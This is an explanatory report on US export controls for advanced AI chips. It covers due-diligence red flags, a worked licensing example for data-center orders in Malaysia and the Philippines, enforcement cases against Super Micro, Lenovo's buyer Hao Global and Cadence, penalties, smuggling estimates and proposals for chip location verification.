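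Two of the flags concern a customer's buying history. One applies if the customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, and the other if it received some before then but many more since. Almost any growing data center company fits one of these descriptions, so a seller learns little about a customer's honesty from either flag alone. The seller has to find out whether the customer has enough tenants and money to explain its growth.

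For new customers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, BIS recommends checking when the company was founded, who owns it, and whether the order fits its business. The seller should ask the customer for an end-user certificate and ask the data center to state in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS suggests confirming such statements with a site visit or an independent auditor. Several of these recommendations also cover American customers, presumably because a smuggler can buy servers inside the United States and export them later.

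BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Ten megawatts can power about 7,840 chips, not counting cooling. That is more than ten times the number of H200s that restricted-country firms can now use at one data center without exceeding the limit. A seller that scrutinizes only sites of that size would therefore miss many that the November 2026 rule covers.

### Which checks are binding

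BIS worded the May 2025 document as advice, so a seller does not break the law merely by skipping a site visit. The older "know your customer" text in the EAR, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, is also guidance. It explains how to avoid acting with "knowledge" of a violation, which the regulations do prohibit.

According to the supplement, a seller can rely on its customer's statements without verifying them unless there is a red flag or the EAR expressly require a check. If a red flag appears, the seller must investigate and then reconsider everything it knows. If it still has concerns, it must drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a license application.

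The seller also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff not to discuss how customers will use the product. BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company. If a salesperson learns over dinner that a Chinese company will rent most of the servers, the seller may have knowledge even if its compliance office never hears about it.

The November 2026 rule makes data centers an exception to the usual reliance on customers. BIS writes in its summary that chip exporters "are required to perform robust due diligence". Under the slightly softer regulatory note, as National Law Review quotes it, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge "will be expected to obtain" information about the data center's customer checks. So a seller that never asks may not commit a separate offense, but it will struggle to deny knowledge later. The duties to notify recipients about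 future use and to keep records are clearly binding.

Some of the supplement's red flags have lost their legal basis or are on hold. Red Flag 28 concerns cloud companies that help train AI models whose weights fall under ECCN 4E091, an entry BIS removed in November, according to Holland & Knight. Red Flag 29, which concerns listed owners whose stakes are unknown, is suspended along with the Affiliates Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues anyway. This appears to conflict with the supplement, where BIS marks the paragraph as stayed, but following the advice is safer.

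### The order

Suppose that in December 2026 a dealer in California receives an order for 100 servers, each with eight H200 chips, from a data center company near Kuala Lumpur. The 800 chips have an aggregate TPP of 12,665,600. Malaysian investors own the data center company, which has no other sites. One of its tenants is a local software company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

A Filipino-owned data center near Manila places an identical order and has a similar tenant. The Philippines is outside Group A:1, so the May 2025 recommendations apply in full, but the data center's location alone doesn't trigger a license requirement.

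| Step | Who has the information? | What would show it? | What if the customer won't answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The chip and server makers | Data sheets and the maker's stated ECCN | The dealer can use published figures |
| Destination | The data center company | Purchase order, installation address, site lease | The dealer has a red flag and should not ship |
| Parties | The data center company and the freight forwarder | Business licenses and dated screening results | The dealer can't finish screening and has a red flag |
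| Ownership | The data center company, the tenant and their owners | Ownership charts, company register extracts, annual reports | The dealer has a red flag |
| End use | The data center company | A list of capacity by tenant, extracts from contracts, a description of customer checks | The dealer presumptively has knowledge of use above the 12 million limit |
| Notice | The dealer | A dated notice and proof of delivery | The dealer must still send the notice |
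| Records | The dealer | A file of everything above | The dealer records the refusal and what it did next |

### Classification and destination

The H200 is well above the 4,800 TPP limit, so the servers fall under 4A090, or under a ".z" paragraph such as 5A992.z if an encryption entry also covers them, regardless of what the customer says.

The dealer needs a license for the Malaysian order because neither the recipient nor the end user is American. It would need one even if the data center had no Chinese tenant. The Manila order does not need a license at this step.

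The remaining steps still matter for the Malaysian order because BIS has to decide whether to approve it. License applicants must obtain documents about the transaction and may not misrepresent or conceal important facts. If the data center refuses to identify its tenants, the dealer can't guess who they are in the application. The dealer could tell BIS about the refusal, but an application without that information seems unlikely to succeed.

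### Parties and ownership

The dealer checks the names and addresses of the data center company, the tenant, the freight forwarder and any other party against the Consolidated Screening List. It also looks for red flags in their behavior, such as a customer declining installation that the dealer normally provides, because installers would see where the servers went.

If the servers leave California after the Affiliates Rule returns in January, the dealer will also need to know whether listed parties own half or more of the data center company. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) warns that the screening list won't show this. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that exporters can't comply without tracing each foreign customer to its ultimate owners.

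To check that the data center company is locally owned, the dealer can start with an extract from the company register. If the extract lists a holding company in another country as a shareholder, the dealer needs that company's records too.

Information about the tenant is harder to get because the dealer has no contract with the tenant. The data center company may have the tenant's ownership chart but not the right to share it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give suppliers and operators the information they now need, so even an honest operator could be unable to answer the dealer's questions.

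The dealer should also ask who is paying for the servers. If the Shenzhen parent provided the money for the data center to buy them on its behalf, the headquarters rule could apply no matter how little capacity the tenant used. A bank record of the deposit or a prepayment clause in the tenant's contract could show this.

### The tenant's share of the computing power

Whether the Manila order needs a license depends mainly on how much capacity the tenant will use. The table compares four possibilities under BIS's reading of the headquarters rule. The comparison rests on three assumptions: the dealer knows the tenant's share, the data center has no other restricted-country customers, and BIS applies the rule's usual presumption of denial to majority users.

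| Chips at the site | Chips the tenant uses | Aggregate TPP | Manila | Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 320 (40%) | 5.1 million | No license | License, case by case |
| 800 | 480 (60%) | 7.6 million | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| 800 | 800 (100%) | 12.7 million | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 12.7 million | License, case by case | License, case by case |

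At 60 percent, the tenant uses more than half of the data center's capacity, so the headquarters rule applies even though the tenant is well below the 12 million TPP limit. In the last row, the order brings the data center from 9,200 H200s to 10,000. The tenant's 8 percent share is far less than half, but it exceeds 12 million TPP, so the new data center control applies.

The tenant with 8 percent gets two-thirds more computing power than the tenant with 60 percent, yet the dealer faces a more favorable review policy in the 8 percent case. This is odd if BIS mainly worries about how much computing power Chinese companies can use. It makes more sense if BIS suspects that a data center with one dominant Chinese tenant is really buying chips for that tenant. But a Chinese company could also be the dominant tenant simply because it was the first to sign up at a data center that a local company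 built for many customers.

The 8 percent result could change if the data center reserves these 100 servers for the tenant and BIS applies the 50 percent test to each item. The tenant would then be the only user of everything the dealer is selling, and the presumption of denial could apply. The dealer should therefore ask which servers the tenant will use, as well as how many.

Small changes in the tenant's contract can also change the outcome. In the 800-chip data center, giving up ten servers would reduce the tenant's share from 60 percent to exactly half, which is not "more than 50 percent". In the 10,000-chip data center, giving up six servers would leave the tenant with 752 chips and about 11.9 million TPP. The dealer cannot tell from a statement that the tenant uses "about half" or "around 12 million" whether the tenant is over the threshold.

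### What the tenant does with the chips

The dealer needs to know what the tenant will do with the chips even if the tenant has only 40 percent of them, because the warning BIS issued in May 2025 sets no minimum number. Under that warning, a seller may need a license if the seller knows that a cloud company will train an AI model for a restricted-country firm and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

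In the certificate BIS recommended at the time, a cloud company attests that it is not providing advanced chips to train AI models for restricted-country firms. If the Manila tenant is training an ordinary customer service chatbot, the data center can't honestly sign, even though the sale may be lawful without a license. A dealer that insists on the standard wording gives the data center a reason to lie. The dealer would learn more by asking for the tenant's name, its maximum capacity and a description of its work.

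### If the data center will not discuss its tenants

If the Manila data center confirms that it has a Chinese tenant but refuses to give the tenant's share, the dealer is presumed to know that the data center will exceed the 12 million limit.

The dealer might overcome that presumption with other evidence. Restricted-country firms would have to use at least 758 of the 800 chips, or almost 95 percent, to exceed the limit. If a local bank shows the dealer a contract reserving 100 chips for its own use, at most 700 remain for anyone else, too few to exceed the limit.

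The bank's contract does not resolve the concern under the headquarters rule, because the Chinese tenant could still use all 700 remaining chips, or 87.5 percent of the total. The presumption in the November rule applies only to the new data center control, so BIS would have to prove knowledge under the headquarters rule without it. But the dealer knows that there is a Chinese tenant and that the data center is hiding the tenant's share. If the dealer ships anyway, BIS could well argue that it deliberately avoided learning the rest. The dealer should turn down the order or apply for a license.

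### Notice and records

If the Manila tenant has 40 percent and nothing else looks wrong, the dealer can ship without a license but must send the data center the notice about later changes in use. Jones Day describes this as a duty to notify, so the data center's refusal to sign an acknowledgment would not by itself stop the sale, though it would be a reason to ask more questions. Katten describes the notice as covering unlicensed shipments, which suggests that the dealer would not have to send one for the Malaysian shipment, since that would go under a license. The dealer would have to follow any license conditions instead.

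BIS also recommends telling customers, before doing any business with them, that the chips are subject to the EAR and need a license for certain countries. This earlier notice is voluntary, but it makes it harder for a customer to claim later that it did not know.

The dealer should keep dated copies of the TPP calculation, the screening results, the ownership charts, the list of tenants' capacity and its correspondence about any red flags. National Law Review notes that BIS expects sellers to keep records of the data center's own customer checks. BIS has posted reporting instructions and answers to common questions for the November rule. Because BIS warns that the instructions may change, the dealer should save a copy of the version it used.

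### What the checks cost

No one appears to have published measurements of what these checks cost a typical seller. Law firms describe the burden in general terms. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) says that researching owners can be difficult without the right tools, enough time and a good relationship with the customer, and it advises companies to budget for screening software. Law firms earn money from compliance work, so they have some reason to emphasize its difficulty.

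The checks are likely to be a bigger problem for universities and small companies than for large data centers, unless sellers do less checking on small orders. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, the order is worth $32 million. If the ownership research, legal advice and a site visit cost $50,000, they would add less than 0.2 percent to the price. The same work would add almost 16 percent to the price of a single $320,000 server.

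Delay could cost more than the checks. At 8 percent interest, borrowing the $32 million during a 90-day wait for a license would cost about $630,000. The data center would also lose three months of rent from its tenants. These figures are illustrative, but such costs are one reason a buyer might choose Manila over Kuala Lumpur even if BIS were certain to approve the Malaysian order.

### How reliable the documents are

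There is also little public evidence of how often end-user certificates are false. Investigators find some false certificates when a scheme fails, but nobody can count the ones that go undetected. The person who signs a certificate often has the most to gain from the sale.

BIS seems to recognize this weakness. It tells sellers to look for mismatches in certificates, such as a phone number from a country other than the customer's stated location, and recommends independently confirming what data centers say. Torres Trade Law warns in *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (Legal 500, 2026) that a name, a shipping address and an end-use certificate may no longer be enough. Data centers can share machines among customers and move work between sites, and an intermediary can hide who is using the machines.

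Ownership records have different weaknesses. A register may be accurate when the dealer checks it and out of date a week later, as the British share transfer that followed the Affiliates Rule showed. It may also name a shareholder who holds the shares for someone else, or fail to show that a minority owner appoints most of the directors.

The dealer can give more weight to documents from people who have no stake in the sale. An electricity supply contract for two megawatts would support the data center's claim that it can run 100 servers, which need about one megawatt before cooling. If the Shenzhen parent is a public company, its annual report may list the tenant as a subsidiary. An auditor can visit the building after delivery and compare the servers' serial numbers with the invoice.

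The tenant's share, which determines whether the Manila order needs a license, is much harder to verify. The best evidence is the data center's allocation records, which the operator controls. An auditor could inspect them before the sale, but the tenant could rent another 160 chips the next month and raise its share from 40 to 60 percent. A contract that caps the tenant's capacity and lets the dealer audit it would reduce that risk, if the dealer has enough bargaining power to get one.

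## Enforcement cases against sellers and resellers

American companies have supplied forbidden buyers in China even after collecting signed assurances about who would use the goods. The table covers three cases the Justice Department and BIS have made public since July 2025. Two involve AI chips and admitted or alleged false information about the end user's identity. In the third, a company sold chip-design tools to a university on the Entity List under another name.

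| Case | Items | Main period | Value | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Servers with Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips | 2024 to 2025 | About $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted within weeks | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, one fugitive |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Nvidia H100 and H200 chips | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million exported or attempted | A reseller and his company have pleaded guilty; two other men deny the charges |
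| Cadence | Chip-design software, hardware and technology | September 2015 to September 2020 | $45.3 million | Plea agreement and civil settlement, costing more than $140 million |

### The Super Micro servers

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company, builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against its co-founder and board member Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use and then send them to China without a license.

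According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The indictment charges each man with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the company is not a defendant.

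Sun pleaded guilty in October to those three conspiracies and to conspiring to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives his sentencing date as September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive, so the charges against both remain allegations. The court had set Liaw's trial for November 2, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports a delay until March 2027 that other coverage does not confirm.

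Super Micro's compliance team checked the buyer. It received records naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user, and Super Micro audited that company's purchases in August 2025. Prosecutors say the records were false and the servers on display were non-working replicas. They also say the defendants tried to deceive a Commerce Department inspector in the same way.

An auditor who asked to see a random sample of the servers running would have been much more likely to notice. The warehouse was also suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly and a real data center company wants to switch them on. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, $2.5 billion buys about 62,500 chips. Running them would take roughly 80 megawatts before cooling, so the seller could have asked for the buyer's electricity contract.

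A co-founder's alleged role in the scheme made the compliance team's job harder. A compliance team can't rely on what salespeople say about a customer if they are part of the scheme, so it needs its own contacts at the customer and the data center. Because BIS can attribute employees' knowledge to their company, Super Micro could face a civil case even if its compliance staff were deceived.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged eight people in August 2026 over 130 Super Micro servers, many of which allegedly went to China. Staff from Nvidia and Super Micro had visited the data center where the buyer said it would install the servers. Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager knew the space was too small and hid this from the company's reviewers. Nvidia says its own investigation found no sign that its employee knew of the alleged diversion.

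Customer checks sometimes work. After US prosecutors charged three other people in a second server case, Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

### Operation Gatekeeper

On December 8, 2025, the day President Trump announced he would allow H200 sales to China, the Justice Department disclosed a smuggling investigation involving the same chip. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme.

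The seller was Lenovo, a computer company with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reports that Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from it for around $160 million, or about $23,000 each. His first purchase was 60 boards worth $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. He later named an AI company in Thailand as the end user for a $55.6 million order, but BIS agents detained the first shipment in February 2025.

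Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. That is roughly 2,200 chips at Hsu's average price.

Lenovo calls its part a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. But Hao Global was an unlikely buyer. Hsu founded it in 2014, but it was inactive until it began buying chips in October 2024. It operated from a vacant office suite. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the US Attorney in Houston called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

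A visit to the office or a request for financial accounts would probably have exposed the problem. Lenovo could also have found phone numbers for the supposed end users independently, then called to ask where they would install the chips. BIS did not publish its detailed red flags for AI chips until May 2025, near the end of the scheme, but its older guidance already warned sellers about customers with little business background and orders that don't fit the buyer's business.

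Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without an export license. They left anyway, and the acknowledgment made it hard for him to claim later that he had not known the rule.

The Justice Department also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle chips under false descriptions. It charged Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Both have pleaded not guilty. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing scheduled for February 18, 2026, but his sentence does not appear to have been widely reported.

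### Cadence and the listed university

Cadence Design Systems, based in San Jose, sells chip design tools. One of its Chinese customers, Central South CAD Center, was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work.

BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 unlicensed sales and loans to the alias between September 2015 and September 2020. The items were either EAR99 or in lightly controlled categories such as 3B991 and 3D991. Cadence could have sold them to many other Chinese customers without a license.

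Screening the customer's name would not have revealed the problem, because BIS added the alias to the university's entry only in June 2022. But people at Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had plenty of other evidence:

- The customer's address in the company's database did not exist, but it closely resembled one on the university's campus.
- Sales staff addressed training invitations for the customer's employees to the university.
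- Technicians worked at the site, which one of them described as a military campus.
- A Cadence vice president told a colleague that the customer was the design arm of a supercomputer maker.
- A credit manager could find almost nothing about the customer online or in commercial credit databases.

The finance department treated the missing information as a credit problem and considered the customer's payment history. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million in goods. In 2019 Cadence asked the customer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. This meant relying on the customer to answer the decisive question, although it had the most reason to lie.

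Some employees in China also hid what they knew. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes a 2015 email in which the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Staff involved in the sales earned commissions, so raising the problem could have cost them money.

Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020, when a change in BIS's rules on military users led them to check customers more closely. They stopped the sales, but Cadence then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with the customer. Moving the software and technology to Phytium violated General Prohibition 10, because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were illegal. BIS also charged Cadence over downloads by three other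 listed companies, including Huawei and SMIC, whose access Cadence's systems had not fully blocked.

On July 28, 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) provides for a fine of $72.5 million, forfeiture of $45.3 million and three years' probation. BIS also imposed a civil penalty of $95 million (*Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2025). The agencies credited some payments toward each other's penalties, so the total came to just over $140 million.

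### Maximum penalties and time limits

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who willfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company's fine can be much larger, because a general federal law allows a court to fine it up to twice the gain from the offense. In Cadence's case, that maximum was $90.6 million.

For a civil violation, BIS can impose a penalty of twice the transaction's value or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was $374,474 after the January 2025 inflation adjustment. One unlicensed server worth $320,000 could bring a penalty of $640,000, while a $10,000 spare part could bring one of $374,474. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which could hurt a server maker more than the fine.

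Prison sentences can be far below the maximum. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

The government generally has five years to bring a civil or criminal case under the Export Control Reform Act. In 2024 Congress extended the limit for violations of the main sanctions statute to ten years, but did not extend it for violations of the Act. The five-year limit is less restrictive in conspiracy cases, because the period usually starts with the last act that furthered the conspiracy. A company under investigation may also agree to suspend the time limit, as Cadence did, to earn credit for cooperating.

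### What voluntary self-disclosure gains

A company that reports its own violation can roughly halve the starting point for a civil penalty. BIS's penalty guidelines, revised in September 2024, distinguish between ordinary and "egregious" cases. The table applies the guidelines to the $45.3 million of unlawful sales in Cadence's 56 transactions, assuming a statutory maximum of twice that value.

| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
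|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the transaction value: $22.7 million | Up to the transaction value: $45.3 million |
| Egregious case | Up to half the statutory maximum: $45.3 million | Up to the statutory maximum: $90.6 million |

BIS then adjusts the amount for factors such as the company's cooperation and the quality of its compliance program. It can treat a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A company generally gets credit for reporting a violation only if it does so before the government learns of it from another source, so a report made after agents detain a shipment is usually too late.

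Disclosure can matter even more in a criminal case. Under the policy that applied to Cadence, a company that reported promptly to the Justice Department's National Security Division, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could generally expect to avoid prosecution if there were no aggravating factors. Reporting only to BIS did not qualify. Cadence did not disclose voluntarily, and it received only partial credit for cooperation because it did not volunteer some relevant messages or arrange certain interviews in China. Its fine was 20 percent, or about $18 million, below the maximum.

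For a small or accidental violation, reporting is usually the safer choice. The decision is harder if managers suspect that employees acted knowingly, because the report may start a criminal investigation of them. But managers can't be sure that nobody else will report the violation. In the Gatekeeper case, agents learned about chips in a New Jersey warehouse from a source they have not publicly identified.

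### Who is liable when a distributor makes the sale

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to distributors, which may sell to other resellers. The company that exports the goods without a required license faces the most legal risk, because civil liability usually doesn't depend on what it knew. A chipmaker that lawfully sold the chips earlier in the chain is not automatically responsible for a later buyer's export.

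In the Gatekeeper case, Hao Global was responsible for the exports. Lenovo had delivered the chips inside the United States, which is not an export. Lenovo could be liable if it knew when it sold the chips that Hao Global would export them illegally, or if it helped Hao Global do so. Knowledge includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so a domestic seller can be liable even when the customer handles the shipping.

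If the distributor is abroad, however, the server maker is itself an exporter, as when it ships from California to a reseller in Thailand. If the servers are really going to China, the server maker may have made an unlicensed export to China even if it believed the reseller's account. The reseller is separately liable for sending them on to China.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that Nvidia could do "perfect due diligence" and still be let down by a server builder. That describes the law fairly, but in practice the distributor deals with the customer and earns money from the sale, while the chipmaker has more technical knowledge and can cut off supplies. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, for example, well before BIS listed the company.

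### How many chips have reached China

At $40,000 per chip, the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment would contain about 12,750 chips. Adding the 2,200 from the Gatekeeper case gives roughly 15,000, if prosecutors prove the Super Micro figure. This total is a minimum because it includes only chips that investigators have found and described publicly.

Broader estimates have to make assumptions about undetected smuggling. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked from public evidence, including press investigations, and used a wide range because the undetected share is unknown.

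In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At an illustrative price of $60,000 for each of the newer chips, that would be nearly 17,000 chips. This narrower estimate relies less on extrapolation, but black-market sellers may exaggerate their stock, and the newspaper could trace only some of the trade.

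One scheme in the Super Micro allegations would have moved more than 10,000 chips in a few weeks. This makes the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range for smuggling in 2024 look too low, at least if 2024 was similar to 2025. Their median is harder to test, but it is about 16 percent of the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Smuggling could therefore be large and still be smaller than licensed sales.

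Nvidia disputes that diversion is a major problem. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. The company later told The Wire China that building data centers from smuggled products was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that it does not support or repair restricted products. It also said China's military has enough domestic chips.

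The guilty pleas since then contradict Huang's statement. Nvidia's technical point holds up better for the largest projects. Lennart Heim, the researcher who estimated Huawei's supply of TSMC dies, thinks such schemes are unlikely to provide the hundred thousand or more chips that the most advanced AI development needs. But he notes that smaller quantities may be enough for research institutions or for military users running simulations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips, close to the number that prosecutors believe Hsu got into China.

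### The staff and money BIS has for checking

BIS has fewer than 600 employees to write rules, decide license applications and investigate violations for all US commercial technology. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. The penalty Applied Materials agreed to pay in February was larger than either budget, though such penalties go to the Treasury, not BIS.

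Checks abroad are a particular weakness. BIS relies on export control officers stationed overseas to visit buyers and see whether goods are where they should be. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that it had only one such officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes most of the diversion-risk countries in the November 2026 rule. BIS can send other staff, but one resident officer can't inspect many data centers regularly.

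The Wire China reports that BIS has steadily lost staff since the start of 2025, including two officials focused on Chinese technology whom the administration reportedly forced out. The November 2026 rule adds license applications and monthly reports to the remaining staff's work. A larger budget will help only slowly, because investigators need time to learn both the chips and the law.

Grunewald supports a bipartisan bill to encourage whistleblowers, and suggests paying them a share of the penalty. This could be a cheap way to find violations. In the Cadence case, for example, many employees had seen evidence of who the customer was years before the company's lawyers did.

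### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

A chip that could prove roughly where it is would make some inspections unnecessary. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another device can't easily answer for it.

Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometers of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a chip there would take at least about 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because network delays can slow a message from a chip that hasn't moved.

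Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips, and products containing them, have a location verification mechanism before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had been diverted or that someone had tampered with the mechanism. The department would also study further security features.

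Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that can estimate a chip's location from communication delays, using security features already in its processors. The software was to be available first for Blackwell chips. Because customers would choose whether to install it, it would help honest data centers keep track of their equipment, but smugglers would not install it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for US chip companies, objects to a mandate for chips to report their location. The industry worries that Congress would require technology that nobody has tested at scale, and that foreign customers would distrust the chips. The second concern has some basis. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia has also warned that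 built-in "kill switches" would give hackers a target, though a location check doesn't need the ability to shut a chip down.

Location checks could have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme, because a non-working replica can't respond to a message and a server in China would respond too slowly. They might have helped less in the Gatekeeper case. The bill's requirement applies before export, so Lenovo's domestic sale might not have triggered it, although chipmakers would probably put the same feature in every chip. The checks would not reveal a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips would be where the seller said they were.

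A trial on chips bound for the diversion-risk countries would answer the industry's technical objection better than further argument. BIS could make participation a license condition for those countries and compare the results with physical inspections. The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026 and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, either separately or in the annual defense bill.
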